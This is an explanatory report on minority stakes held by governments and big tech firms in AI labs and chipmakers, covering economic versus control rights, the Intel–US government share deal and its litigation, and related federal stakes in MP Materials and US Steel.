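# Government and Big Tech Stakes in AI Labs and Chip Firms: Intel, OpenAI–Microsoft and Anthropic–Google

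## What a stake in a company lets its owner decide

Governments and large technology companies now own parts of several firms that develop artificial intelligence (AI) or make the chips it runs on. In August 2025 Intel, the American chipmaker, announced that the US government would take 9.9% of its shares. Microsoft holds roughly 27% of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, according to OpenAI in October 2025. Google holds 13.4% of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). All three are minority stakes, meaning less than half of a company's shares. Microsoft and Google also sell computing power to the labs they invest in and offer AI models that compete with the labs' models, while the US government both regulates Intel and buys chips from it.

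The size of a stake alone is a poor guide to what an investor can decide. Company law lets a firm separate a share's financial rights from its voting rights, and contracts can give an outsider influence without any shares.

### Economic rights and control rights

Economic rights entitle a shareholder to a share of the company's profits and of the proceeds if someone buys it. Control rights let their holder decide or block what the company does, through votes, board appointments or contracts. In the simplest company, every share carries the same rights, so the owner of 27% of the shares receives 27% of the dividends and casts 27% of the votes.

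OpenAI differs greatly from that pattern. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and Microsoft have almost the same economic rights in OpenAI's for-profit company but very different control rights. The foundation holds 26% and appoints the board, while Microsoft holds 27% and does not (Pritchard, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, 2026). Fortune (2025) also reported that the nonprofit kept control after the restructuring that gave Microsoft its stake.

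The economists Hart and Moore argued in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (1990) that a firm can always get part of another firm's profits by contract, and needs to own the other firm only if it wants control over that firm's assets. By that standard, an investor without votes is closer to the holder of a profit-sharing contract than to an owner.

### Why it matters who decides unforeseen cases

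An investor's votes in a company are valuable mainly because no real contract can specify what each side must do in every future event. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Grossman and Hart distinguished specific rights, which a contract spells out, from residual rights, which cover whatever the contract leaves open. They defined ownership as the purchase of the residual rights.

Hart's *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (2017) illustrates the idea with a power plant that locates next to a coal mine and signs a long contract fixing the coal's quantity, quality and price. Nobody can list every possible impurity in advance, and ten years later ash turns out to be the problem. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract may allow the mine to deliver it. The plant's owner can ask for cleaner coal, but there is no other supplier nearby, so the mine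 can charge heavily for the change. Economists call this the hold-up problem. An owner who foresees it may build the plant at an equal distance from several mines, even though transport then costs more.

The plant could also buy the mine. It would then hold the residual rights and could order low-ash coal. But the mine's manager, now an employee, would need permission to try a new idea and might have to give up part of the gain, which weakens the manager's incentive to come up with one. Moving control therefore has a drawback as well as a benefit, and the better arrangement depends on whose investment matters more.

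Hart then replaces the power plant with an investor who puts money into the mine. A promised share of the profits may not protect the investor enough, because the manager can take a large salary, reinvest earnings instead of paying dividends, or stay in the job when someone else would do it better. Votes protect the investor by allowing them to replace the manager, but also expose the manager to an investor who cares only about profit. Hart cites work by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton showing that, under some assumptions, it is best to let control depend on events. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found such terms in venture capital contracts. An investor may gain control of the board if earnings fall below a set level, and lose most control rights if the firm does very well.

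Hart adds, however, that buying the mine achieves little if nobody can replace its manager, who could then demand a huge raise for following the order. This probably applies more to an AI company that depends on a small number of researchers than to a mine.

### The instruments

Investors and companies divide economic and control rights with a fairly small set of tools.

- A voting share carries economic rights and a vote at shareholders' meetings. Anthropic's Class A shares, which the public can buy on the Nasdaq exchange, have one vote each.
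- A non-voting share carries economic rights but no vote, except where the law requires one. Google's shares in Anthropic, which belong to Class N, are an example.
- A board seat is a place among the directors, who appoint the chief executive and approve major decisions. Before Anthropic listed its shares, its board had seven seats, as loops described in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026): common shareholders filled two, investors with voting preferred shares filled one, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, had the right to fill four.
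- A board observer attends directors' meetings without a vote. An investor with an observer might learn early of a planned merger and still have no say in it.
- A veto right lets its holder block a named decision. A lender, for instance, may insist that a company take on no further debt without the lender's consent.
- An information right entitles its holder to accounts or plans that the company does not publish. The US government has no such right at Intel.
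- A golden share is a special share, often a single one, that lets its holder veto named decisions whatever its economic value. A government that privatises an airport might keep one in order to stop a sale to a foreign buyer.
- A warrant is a right to buy new shares at a fixed price, sometimes only if a stated event occurs. The US government can buy a further 5% of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, which manufactures chips.
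- A convertible note is a loan that can turn into shares on agreed terms. Amazon holds notes of this kind from Anthropic and can convert them only while its stake is at or below 12%, according to Lichtenberg.

Organizing a company as a public benefit corporation affects what a shareholder's vote can achieve, because directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company's conduct affects. This legal form does not determine who elects the directors. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its public offering, gives the company's purpose as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

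A vote can add nothing to the price of a share. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, Google, Microsoft and five chip companies bought non-voting Class N shares at $83 each, the same price the public paid for voting Class A shares (Anthropic, 2026). This is less odd given that Class N shares generally become voting shares when their holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer. The public's votes also decide very little, since the company's seven co-founders hold a special share with 50.1% of the general vote. Anthropic warned in its filing that Class A shareholders' votes will usually make no difference to the result (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026).

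### An invented company with 100 shares

Suppose an AI developer has 100 ordinary shares. Investor A holds 27 voting shares, investor B holds 14 non-voting shares, and other shareholders hold the remaining 59, all voting. The founder holds a special 101st share that carries 50.1% of the vote and no claim on profits, much like the co-founders' share at Anthropic.

The 86 ordinary voting shares carry the other 49.9% of the votes. A holds 27 of these shares, which gives it 27/86 of 49.9%, or about 15.7% of the votes. Without the founder's special share, A would have had 31.4%.

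| Holder | Ordinary shares | Part of profits and sale price | Part of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor A | 27, voting | 27% | 15.7% |
| Investor B | 14, non-voting | 14% | 0% |
| Other shareholders | 59, voting | 59% | 34.2% |
| Founder | None (one special share) | 0% | 50.1% |

If the company pays out $100 million, A receives $27 million, B receives $14 million, the other shareholders receive $59 million and the founder receives nothing. But the directors decide whether to pay it out, and the founder elects the directors. If each seat goes to the candidate with the most votes, the founder fills every seat, even when all the other shareholders vote together. The founder would lose part of this power if the company's charter reserved seats for someone else, as Anthropic's does for its trust.

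The board and then the shareholders must normally approve a sale of the whole company. Under a simple majority rule, the founder alone can approve or block a sale. Since the special share earns nothing from the sale, the founder may refuse an offer that would make everyone else rich. Hart describes this risk in cases where a manager has all the control and the investor has only a claim on money.

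Small changes in the rules matter a good deal here. If the charter required two-thirds of the vote for a sale, the founder and A would fall just short with a combined 65.8%, and the other shareholders could block the sale if nearly all of them opposed it. A could also negotiate a contractual veto, which would let it block any sale even if it held only one share. If B's shares gained votes when sold to an outsider, as Anthropic's Class N shares generally do, the buyer would have 7% of the vote and A's portion would drop to about 13.5%, while the founder's would stay at 50.1%.

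### Adding a contract for computing power

Now suppose the company signs a contract making B its only supplier of computing power. Every number in the table stays the same, and B still cannot elect a director. But B owns the data centres, so it decides whatever the contract leaves open. That might include which customers get new chips first, who waits during a shortage, or what the company pays when the contract ends.

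Hart and Moore treat ownership of an asset as the power to exclude others from using it. In their example, a chef can spend 100 on learning a cuisine that only one customer, a tycoon on a luxury yacht, will pay for, and the tycoon values the service at 240. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs an agreement with both the skipper and the tycoon. An equal three-way split gives the chef 80, which is less than the cost of learning the cuisine, so the chef doesn't learn it. If the chef owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable, so the chef splits the 240 only with the tycoon and gets 120, enough to cover the cost of learning.

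The AI company is in the chef's position, B is in the skipper's, and a large customer is in the tycoon's. A product that costs 100 to develop and is worth 240 may never appear, because the company expects B and the customer each to take a third of the value after it has spent the money, leaving it only 80. The example makes two strong assumptions, equal bargaining power and no long-term contract. A contract that fixed prices and quantities for several years would protect the company on those terms, and B could decide only what the contract left open.

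B's 14% stake gives it little reason not to raise the price it charges the company. If B charges $100 million more, the company's profits fall by $100 million and B's share of them falls by $14 million, so B is still $86 million better off before tax.

The contract also changes who can stop a sale. If B may end the contract when the company changes hands, a buyer risks paying for an AI developer with nothing to run its models on. The founder can still refuse a sale alone, but might not be able to complete one without B's consent. As a supplier, B also has to know roughly how much capacity the company will need and when, though no information right entitles it to this. Similarly, Lichtenberg reported that Anthropic warns investors that its cloud providers may gain insight into its operations that helps their competing products.

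B's actual power depends on what each side would lose by walking away. A supplier can become dependent on its customer too. OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion of revenue in the quarter ending 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total, as Bishop reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026). The customer can also spread its purchases among suppliers, like the power plant built between several mines. Anthropic has large contracts with both Google and Amazon. OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, as amended in April 2026, lets OpenAI offer its products through any cloud provider.

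### The three main cases

None of the three investors below chooses a majority of the board of the company it has a stake in. Microsoft's percentage is on an "as-converted" basis, which counts every claim that can turn into shares as if it already had.

| Investor and company | Size of stake | Votes | Board seats | Other ties | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government in Intel | 9.9% (August 2025 agreement) | Votes with Intel's board, with limited exceptions | None | Conditional warrant for a further 5%; federal grants; supply of secure chips to the Defense Department | Intel |
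| Microsoft in OpenAI | About 27% (October 2025) | No control; the OpenAI Foundation controls the company | The Foundation appoints the board | Non-exclusive technology licence through 2032; capped share of OpenAI's revenue through 2030; main cloud provider | OpenAI, OpenAI, Pritchard, Fortune |
| Google in Anthropic | 13.4% (November 2026) | None, except where the law requires them | Its shares elect no directors | Anthropic's commitment to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033; resale of Claude; competing Gemini models | Lichtenberg, Anthropic |

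## Intel: federal grants exchanged for shares

The US government got its Intel stake without committing new money. The Commerce Department had awarded Intel about $8.9 billion in grants that it had not yet paid, and in August 2025 it agreed to release the money in return for new shares. Whether the trade was fair to Intel's other shareholders depends largely on how much of the money the company would have received anyway.

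### The grants before August 2025

Intel was the largest beneficiary of the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that funds semiconductor manufacturing and research in the US. The *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) by Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, describes two awards. In November 2024 the Commerce Department agreed to pay Intel up to $7.8 billion as it reached milestones at factories in Arizona, New Mexico, Ohio and Oregon. If Intel missed a project's final deadline, the department could suspend payments or cancel part of the award. The other award, made in September 2024, was worth up to $3 billion under Secure Enclave, a programme that pays for making defence and intelligence chips in a special facility. The November agreement gave the government no right to shares. Paisner believes the same is true of the Secure Enclave award, whose terms are secret.

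By 28 June 2025, Intel had received $2.2 billion of the construction money and asked for another $850 million it had already earned. Roughly $4.8 billion depended on future milestones.

David Zinsner, Intel's chief financial officer, called the construction agreement "ironclad" in December 2024. But in March 2025 the Trump administration paused the remaining payments so it could renegotiate, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). President Trump told Congress that month to get rid of the CHIPS Act. Intel then warned investors that it no longer knew when the government would pay.

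### The demand for shares

On 5 August 2025, Republican Senator Tom Cotton wrote to Intel's chairman to ask about chief executive Lip-Bu Tan's investments in Chinese companies, some of which reportedly had ties to the Chinese military. Two days later, Trump wrote on social media that Tan was "highly CONFLICTED and must resign, immediately", but gave no details of the alleged conflicts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Urges Intel CEO to Step Down, Calling Him ‘Conflicted’* (2025).

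Tan went to the White House on 11 August. Trump later said that he had asked Tan for 10% of Intel at the meeting and that Tan had said he would consider it. Trump also said that Tan "walked in wanting to keep his job" and ended up giving the country $10 billion.

About a week after the meeting, David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, made Intel an oral offer. The department would release $8.9 billion in grants in exchange for about a tenth of Intel's stock. The details became public only in November 2026, when WIRED reported on newly unredacted papers from Paisner's lawsuit. *‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) quotes Intel's notes of a call between Shapiro and the company's chief financial officer. Shapiro warned against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation" and said Trump expected to announce the deal that Friday. He accepted that the board could refuse,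 but said refusal would have consequences he could not predict. He also told Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers.

Intel's directors met on 14, 20 and 22 August. According to the minutes of the 20 August meeting, the proposed economic terms were "not, in their current form, attractive to the company". The board approved the deal on 22 August, and Intel announced it the same day.

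Intel's lawyers say that the board did negotiate and won better terms, including the immediate release of the grants. Intel did get the money quickly, receiving all $5.695 billion left in the construction award on 27 August, although the contract had set no deadline. Paisner also accuses the directors of negotiating for a promise that the government would vote with them, which fits Intel's account of the talks better than his own. Still, the basic exchange of about a tenth of Intel's stock for grants it had already won hardly changed between Shapiro's offer and the final contract.

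### What the shares cost and what they are worth

Intel's press release gave a price of $20.47 a share. Multiplying this by 433,323,000 shares gives $8.87 billion, which matches the grants. The price is an average, because Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 22 August, the securities filing on the agreement, splits the deal into two parts with slightly different prices. The last column below uses Intel's closing price of $57.40 on 27 November 2026.

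| Source of the money | Amount | Shares | Price per share | Value at $57.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act construction award | $5.695 billion | 274.6 million | $20.74 | $15.8 billion |
| Secure Enclave | $3.175 billion | 158.7 million, in escrow at first | $20.00 | $9.1 billion |
| Total | $8.870 billion | 433.3 million | $20.47 | $24.9 billion |

SiliconANGLE's *Trump says US government will take 10% stake in Intel* (2025) described the price of $20.47 a share as slightly below that day's closing price. But three days later Trump valued the shares at about $11 billion, or roughly $25 each, which would make the discount nearly a fifth.

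The government's stake is also slightly smaller than 9.9%, because that figure compares the new shares with the roughly 4.38 billion shares Intel had before the deal. After Intel issued the new shares, the total was about 4.81 billion, and the government held roughly 9%. Its percentage fell after August 2026, when Intel sold more stock and the government chose not to buy any.

The government has a large unrealized gain on its Intel shares. Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel’s stock sale* (2026) put the government's return at 375% in August 2026. By late November the gain was about 180%, or $16 billion, after Intel's shares had their worst day since 1974. Part of this gain depends on the government receiving all the shares in escrow.

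The cost to Intel's other shareholders is harder to calculate because nobody knows how much of the grant money the government would have paid without a deal. If the new shares were worth $11 billion and the government would have paid all the grants anyway, the deal cost them the full $11 billion. If it would have paid half, the cost was about $6.6 billion. If it would have paid nothing, Intel sold the shares for $8.9 billion, and the cost was about $2.1 billion. These figures leave out anything else Intel gained, such as looser conditions or the administration's goodwill.

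Paisner takes the first view, as did Trump when he wrote "I PAID ZERO FOR INTEL". The $4.8 billion that still depended on milestones is evidence against that view. Harrell (2025), in *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms*, notes that Intel had repeatedly delayed its Ohio factory and planned layoffs in Oregon and Arizona, and thinks it plausible that the company could not have met its commitments. But Intel certified in August 2025 that it had already spent at least $7.865 billion on eligible costs, about as much as the whole award. It would probably have received a good part of the money if the government had kept to the original agreement.

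### Which conditions the government gave up

The Commerce Department also released Intel from most of the conditions on the construction award. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 27 August, Intel no longer has to reach the project milestones, follow workforce policies beyond what the law requires, or give the government a share of a project's cash flow above a set level. Intel still cannot spend the money on dividends, share buybacks or factories abroad. It also still faces limits on expanding production in certain foreign countries, joint research and licensing with certain foreign entities, and a change of control involving a prohibited buyer. If Intel breaks these rules, the department may be able to demand some or all of the money back.

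The government thus gave up its claim on what Intel built in exchange for shares in the company. Taxpayers would profit from a rise in Intel's share price even if the Ohio factory, which the grant was meant to support, never opened.

The escrow terms create an odd incentive. Intel placed 158.7 million shares in escrow and releases one to the government for every $20 of Secure Enclave money it receives. If some of that money never arrives, for whatever reason, the government receives half of the remaining shares without paying for them and Intel cancels the other half.

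If the government paid none of the $3.17 billion, it would still get 79.4 million shares, worth about $2 billion at $25 a share, roughly the price when the two sides signed. If it paid in full, it would get all 158.7 million shares, but at that price they would be worth only $0.8 billion more than the payment. The two choices are worth the same at $40 a share, and at $57.40 paying in full is better by about $1.4 billion. The government also wants the secure chips, so it had a good reason to pay even when the share price was low.

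### How the government must vote

The government has no board seat or information rights at Intel, and it promised that the Commerce Department would vote for the board's nominees and proposals and against any others.

The department may vote as it likes in three situations:

- The proposal would have Intel break the share agreement or the warrant.
- The proposal seeks to end Intel's relationship with the US government or would seriously harm it.
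- The proposal would make it much harder for Intel to meet its obligations under the agreement or the warrant.

The government also never has to cast a vote that would break the law. A shareholder proposal to stop making chips for the Defense Department would probably fall under the second exception, but an ordinary dispute over executive pay or a new director would not fall under any of them.

The promise in effect gives the board a block of supporting votes. If every share votes and the government holds 9%, an investor who wants to replace the directors needs about 55% of the votes held by everyone else. If the government held non-voting shares, a bare majority would be enough. Paisner says the board should have issued non-voting stock or neutralised the votes in some other way, and accuses it of taking the voting power for itself. Intel told investors that the arrangement would reduce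 other shareholders' influence over the choice of directors.

*I helped expose Intel China corporate governance crisis* (2025), an opinion piece in Fortune, makes the opposite criticism, treating the promise as an admission that the government lacks the will or ability to control Intel's leadership. Both criticisms can be right, because the votes the government gave up went to the directors.

The government can also influence Intel in ways other than voting. Before Tan announced the August 2026 stock sale, he called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who approved of the idea, according to Semafor. None of the terms Intel has disclosed required Tan to ask. But the government also regulates Intel and buys its chips, so Intel may consult it even without a formal veto.

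The government could not sell its shares for the first year. Since 27 August 2026 it has been able to sell those not held in escrow, but only through offerings to a broad group of investors, so it cannot sell the whole block to one buyer. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025) of 5 September registered the shares for resale and stated that Intel would receive none of the proceeds.

### The warrant and the foundry

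The government's warrant lets it buy up to 240.5 million Intel shares at $20 each, but only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business. The warrant expires in August 2030, five years after the closing.

The warrant is meant to make a sale or spin-off of the foundry expensive. At a share price of $57.40, the government could pay $4.8 billion for stock worth $13.8 billion, a gain of about $9 billion, mostly at the expense of Intel's other shareholders. A board that wanted to sell the foundry would have to get a price high enough to make up for that loss. Together with the shares the government already held, the warrant would have given it about 13% of Intel at the time of the deal.

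The penalty rises and falls with the share price. At $25 the same gain was only about $1.2 billion, and at $20 or less the government would gain nothing by exercising the warrant immediately. This is a weakness, because Intel is most likely to consider selling the foundry when it is short of money and its shares are cheap. Harrell notes that Intel reportedly considered breaking up its business in 2025.

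The warrant also covers only ownership of the foundry, so Intel can sell up to 49% without triggering it. Intel could probably also delay factories or cut production, as long as it kept its majority. PC Gamer's *Intel warns its deal with the US government may be bad* relayed reports that the deal would not prevent a sale of the factories. That is correct in that Intel may still sell them if it accepts that doing so could trigger the warrant.

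### Paisner's lawsuit

Paisner sued Intel's directors, Lutnick and the Commerce Department in Delaware's Court of Chancery on 5 March 2026. Most of his case is a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any damages go to the company. He makes four claims:

- The directors breached their duties to Intel by approving the deal without properly examining its legality or the alternatives.
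- They wasted Intel's assets by issuing billions of dollars of stock for money the company had already earned or had a right to receive.
- The agreement is void because no law allows the government to take the shares.
- The voting promise weakened the votes of Paisner and other shareholders. He brings this claim on his own behalf.

He wants the court to cancel the government's shares and warrant, return the escrowed stock to Intel and award damages.

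Normally a shareholder must first ask the board to bring such a suit. Paisner argues that asking would have been pointless because the directors feared Trump would attack them as he had attacked Tan, and because the voting promise benefited them personally. He also objects to Intel's choice of Skadden, the law firm that advised the board on the deal after promising the administration $100 million of free legal work in March 2025, some of it for the Commerce Department.

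Paisner says the board had no legal opinion certifying that the agreement was lawful. Intel did publish an opinion on the validity of the shares and the warrant two weeks after the deal, but Skadden wrote it. Such opinions usually address whether a company has issued its shares properly, not whether the buyer had the power to acquire them.

The Commerce Department moved the case to federal court on 10 April 2026. Lutnick argued that it belonged there, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). The docket in Justia's *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026) shows that Intel and the department each asked Judge Richard Andrews to dismiss the case on 21 May. The court set a hearing for 10 December 2026, so the case was still undecided as of 5 December.

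Shapiro's warnings help Paisner show that the government put pressure on Intel, but they may also help the directors. If refusing would have seriously harmed Intel, a loyal board could reasonably have accepted. Paisner's case against the directors is stronger if they were protecting themselves, or if they never considered alternatives such as suing for the grants or raising money elsewhere. His claim that the agreement is void doesn't depend on their motives.

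A victory for Paisner could create new problems for Intel. He wants the shares cancelled but does not ask Intel to return the grants, because he thinks the money already belongs to Intel. The government would presumably disagree, and might argue that the original agreement, with its milestones and profit-sharing, applies again.

### Whether the CHIPS Act allows the exchange

The CHIPS Act directs the Commerce Department to provide "Federal financial assistance" that encourages companies to build chip factories in the US. The Act mentions grants and loans but does not explicitly allow or forbid taking shares in return, so people disagree about whether the department may do so.

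Harrell says the government could defend the deal by citing the law that funded the CHIPS programme, which lets the Commerce Department make contracts, grants and "other transactions" on terms it considers appropriate. A federal regulation also defines financial assistance to include forms it doesn't name. If buying shares counts as one of those forms, the department had the authority it needed. Harrell calls this reading expansive but not implausible. The Justice Department, which is defending Commerce, goes further and argues that the Act "expressly" permits the arrangement, TechSpot reported, though the Act's text doesn't mention equity.

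Paisner argues that only Congress can make the government part-owner of a public company. In 2018, for example, Congress created the Development Finance Corporation, which invests abroad, and explicitly authorised it to buy equity as a minority investor. In *Trump administration’s dealing in companies is on shaky ground*, Taylor-Kale (2026), a former assistant secretary of defence, names this agency and the Small Business Administration among the few with such powers, and calls the use of the CHIPS Act and similar laws to acquire shares a potentially illegal shift.

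History also offers some support for Paisner. Harrell writes that since the 1950s the government has mostly taken stakes in private companies as part of temporary bailouts. Congress authorised both the 1980 rescue of the carmaker Chrysler, which gave the government warrants, and the programme under which the government took shares in banks and General Motors in 2008 and 2009. The Intel agreement sets no deadline for the government to sell its shares.

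In 2022, Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren proposed an amendment requiring the Commerce Department to take warrants or shares from companies that received CHIPS grants, but the Senate did not adopt it. Paisner's side can say that Congress considered equity and chose grants. However, the amendment would have made equity compulsory, so its failure doesn't prove that Congress wanted to ban equity stakes. The Biden administration took the failure as one sign that Congress intended grants and loans. It also believed that most chipmakers would refuse the money if they had to give up shares, and it asked for a part of unexpectedly high profits instead.

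Intel's consent also matters. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had unlawfully seized steel mills against their owners' wishes. Intel's board, by contrast, signed a contract, even if under pressure. The Government Corporation Control Act of 1945 restricts agencies' ability to acquire companies that would act as government agencies, but Harrell sees it mainly as a possible limit on majority stakes.

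Harrell concluded that the deal probably complies with the letter of the CHIPS Act but appears to violate its spirit. Congress wanted the money to encourage new factories, but the department paid Intel faster while releasing it from obligations to build them. He also doubted that anyone would sue soon, since Intel had agreed to the deal and was unlikely to challenge it. Paisner sued about six months later. If Judge Andrews finds that Paisner had no right to bring the case, he may never decide what the CHIPS Act permits.

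### The risks Intel disclosed

In its filing on the agreement, Intel warned investors that Congress, the courts or the executive branch could later find all or part of the deal unauthorised or void. The Commerce Department can also change the agreement on its own to comply with new federal laws, and no other part of the government has promised to support the deal. If the government breaks the contract, Intel may find it hard to enforce, because the government has legal defences that a private company lacks.

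Several other warnings concern Intel's business. Sales outside the US brought in 76% of its revenue in 2024, and foreign governments might treat a company partly owned by the US government differently, for instance under their subsidy rules. Other governments that give Intel grants might ask for shares too, or stop offering grants. Potential partners might avoid a merger or joint venture with a company whose large shareholder also regulates it.

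Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the length of the list is weak evidence of how likely any of them is. Paisner's suit shows that the legal risk, at least, was real. Intel's stock sale of August 2026 suggests that investors were still willing to fund the company despite the warnings.

### Whether government backing attracted investors and customers

Shapiro had suggested that a friendly administration could help Intel with customers. The company's position improved over the next year, but it is hard to tell how much the government contributed.

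SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, agreed to buy $2 billion of Intel stock on 18 August 2025 (Intel, 2025), a week after Tan met Trump and four days before the government's deal. SoftBank may have expected Washington to help Intel, but the government had not yet committed to anything.

In September 2025, Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, agreed to invest $5 billion in Intel at $23.28 a share, about 14% more than the government's price, and to develop processors with it. The timing makes a link to the government's stake more plausible than in SoftBank's case, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the administration had not been involved. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to invest, since it wanted Intel's processors to work closely with its own chips. It did not commit to using Intel's foundry, the business that most needed outside customers.

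Those customers began to show interest later. Bloomberg Government's *Intel CEO Who Won Over Trump and Musk Now Needs a Breakthrough* (2026) reported in May that Apple and Tesla were considering Intel's manufacturing and that demand for its processors had recovered. The same article noted that Intel's shares were flat for the first seven months after Tan took over in March 2025, a period that includes the government's deal. If investors had expected federal ownership to transform the company, the price should have risen sooner.

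By August 2026 Intel was planning to sell $15 billion of stock, partly to pay for its delayed Ohio factory. One person familiar with the sale said it had grown to $20 billion. Semafor took the sale as a sign that Intel could support itself with private money. Tan had earlier indicated that Intel would seek more funding only if there was clear demand for its foundry, so the sale probably also reflects progress with customers.

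The AI boom alone could explain much of this recovery, because it increased demand for processors and for factories to make them. The clearest benefit of the government's deal was the $5.7 billion Intel received within five days. The company had recently reported a $19 billion annual loss and could not be sure of receiving the rest of its grants.

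## Other federal stakes in chip and mineral companies

Intel is the largest of many companies in which the US government has acquired an interest since 2025. The Commerce Department has agreed, at least provisionally, to take shares in about 20 others, mostly in return for research grants. The Defense Department has bought a stake in MP Materials, a rare-earth miner, and guarantees the price of its main product. The president holds a golden share in US Steel. The government also receives a share of the proceeds from Nvidia's chip sales to China, though it has no stake in the company.

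| Arrangement | What the government gave | What it received | Who holds it | Main legal power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS research awards | Research grants | Minority stakes of undisclosed size | Commerce Department | CHIPS Act research programme |
| MP Materials | $400 million, a loan, a price floor and a purchase guarantee | Convertible stock and a warrant, up to about 15% | Defense Department | Defense Production Act, Title III |
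| US Steel | Approval of a foreign takeover | Golden share without economic rights | The president | Defense Production Act, Section 721 |
| Nvidia | Licences to sell certain AI chips to China | 25% tariff on those chips | No shares | Trade Expansion Act, Section 232 |

### Research grants in return for shares

Congress set aside $11 billion for chip research. According to GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), a review by Congress's audit agency, the Commerce Department has cancelled about $7.8 billion of the awards it first made. Most of that money was for Natcast, a nonprofit that was to run research facilities for the whole industry. In September 2025 the department invited new applications and warned that it might ask for shares, warrants, patent licences, royalties or part of a company's revenue in return.

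Three companies had final awards by July 2026, and all three are giving the department shares. xLight received $150 million to develop a light source for making advanced chips, SandboxAQ $500 million to search for new chipmaking materials with AI, and I-Pulse $250 million for chips that work in harsh environments. In May 2026 the department also signed letters of intent with nine quantum computing companies for about $2 billion. According to Particle News, IBM is due to receive half of that money and the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries $375 million.

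Seven more letters followed on 29 July 2026, for a total of $874 million.

| Company | Up to | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | $300 million | Optical links built alongside AI processors |
| Kepler | $245 million | Memory for AI chips |
| Multibeam | $140 million | Stacking and connecting chips |
| Extropic | $75 million | Low-energy chips that compute with thermal noise |
| Thintronics | $50 million | Insulating materials for chip packages |
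| OBSIDIA Semiconductors | $34 million | Detecting counterfeit or malicious components |
| Aeluma | $30 million | Materials for lasers and light detectors |

The official announcement, NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies*, makes "a minority, non-controlling equity stake in each company" a condition of the funding. It gives no percentages, voting terms or rules for selling the shares, and the department still has to approve the final awards. GAO withheld the terms of the completed deals as proprietary, so outsiders cannot tell how large a stake the department took in xLight. Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards to 4 firms* (2026), which covers a further round in October, does not mention shares.

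In the separate programme for factories, USA Rare Earth gave the department shares valued at $277 million for a $277 million grant, and warrants valued at about $302 million for a $1.3 billion loan. If the valuation of the shares is right, the grant contained no subsidy, because the company sold stock to the government at full price. Vulcan Elements and affiliates of Crucible Metals also gave shares for their awards. GAO found that the department now considers how much equity a company offers when deciding how much to pay, which it did not do before.

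The research stakes have a somewhat stronger legal basis than the Intel deal. Congress told the department to set up an investment fund with private partners for chip start-ups and their collaborations with established companies, and investment funds normally buy shares. But by May 2026 the department had not involved the private sector, and it has not explained how its new awards fit the research programmes that Congress required.

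### MP Materials: shares with a guaranteed price

MP Materials is the only American company that mines rare earths, the metals in the strong magnets used in fighter jets, drones and electric cars. In July 2025 the Defense Department agreed to buy $400 million of its preferred stock, making the government its largest shareholder with 15%, according to Argus Media's *US DoD to invest $400mn in rare earth producer MP* (2025). The department can convert this stock into ordinary shares and also holds a ten-year warrant. Quartr's *MP Materials (MP) Status Update summary* (2026) gives 15% as the maximum the department could own. The department also promised a $150 million loan and up to $350 million more for preferred stock, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

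The guarantees are probably worth more to MP than the $400 million. For ten years, the department guarantees MP at least $110 a kilogram for neodymium-praseodymium, the main ingredient of the magnets. It will also buy every magnet made at a new plant, due to open in 2028, for ten years (Center on Global Energy Policy). It guarantees that the plant will earn at least $140 million a year before interest, tax and depreciation.

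If the market price of the metal is $70 a kilogram, the department owes MP the $40 shortfall per kilogram, or about $80 million a year on the 1,994 tonnes that MP sold in 2025. A 15% owner's share of that extra profit is $12 million before tax. The government therefore gets back only a small part of what it pays under the guarantee, even though it is MP's largest shareholder.

The contract has also changed what MP does more than the stock has. MP stopped selling to Chinese customers as part of the agreement, and its loss widened in the third quarter of 2025 (Reuters, *MP Materials quarterly loss widens after halting sales to Chinese customers*, 2025). In the next quarter, the first with the price floor, it earned $9.4 million (MP Materials, 2026). It made an adjusted profit again in the third quarter of 2026, surprising analysts (Lazenby, *MP Materials posts surprise adjusted profit*, 2026).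 A price floor would have raised MP's earnings whether or not the government owned any shares.

The department relied on Title III of the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president build up industries needed for defence through loans, purchases and purchase commitments. The price floor and the magnet contract fit that description more easily than the shares do.

### US Steel: vetoes without money

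The government paid nothing for its golden share in US Steel, which it received in exchange for letting Nippon Steel, a Japanese company, buy the firm. President Biden had blocked the takeover in January 2025 on national security grounds. Trump reopened the case and approved the deal that June, after Nippon promised to invest $11 billion and give the government the share.

US Steel's charter lists nearly a dozen things the company cannot do without the consent of the president or someone he names, according to The Spokesman-Review. Among them are:

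- cutting the $11 billion investment
- changing the company's name or moving its headquarters
- closing or idling existing plants
- moving jobs to other countries
- buying competing businesses

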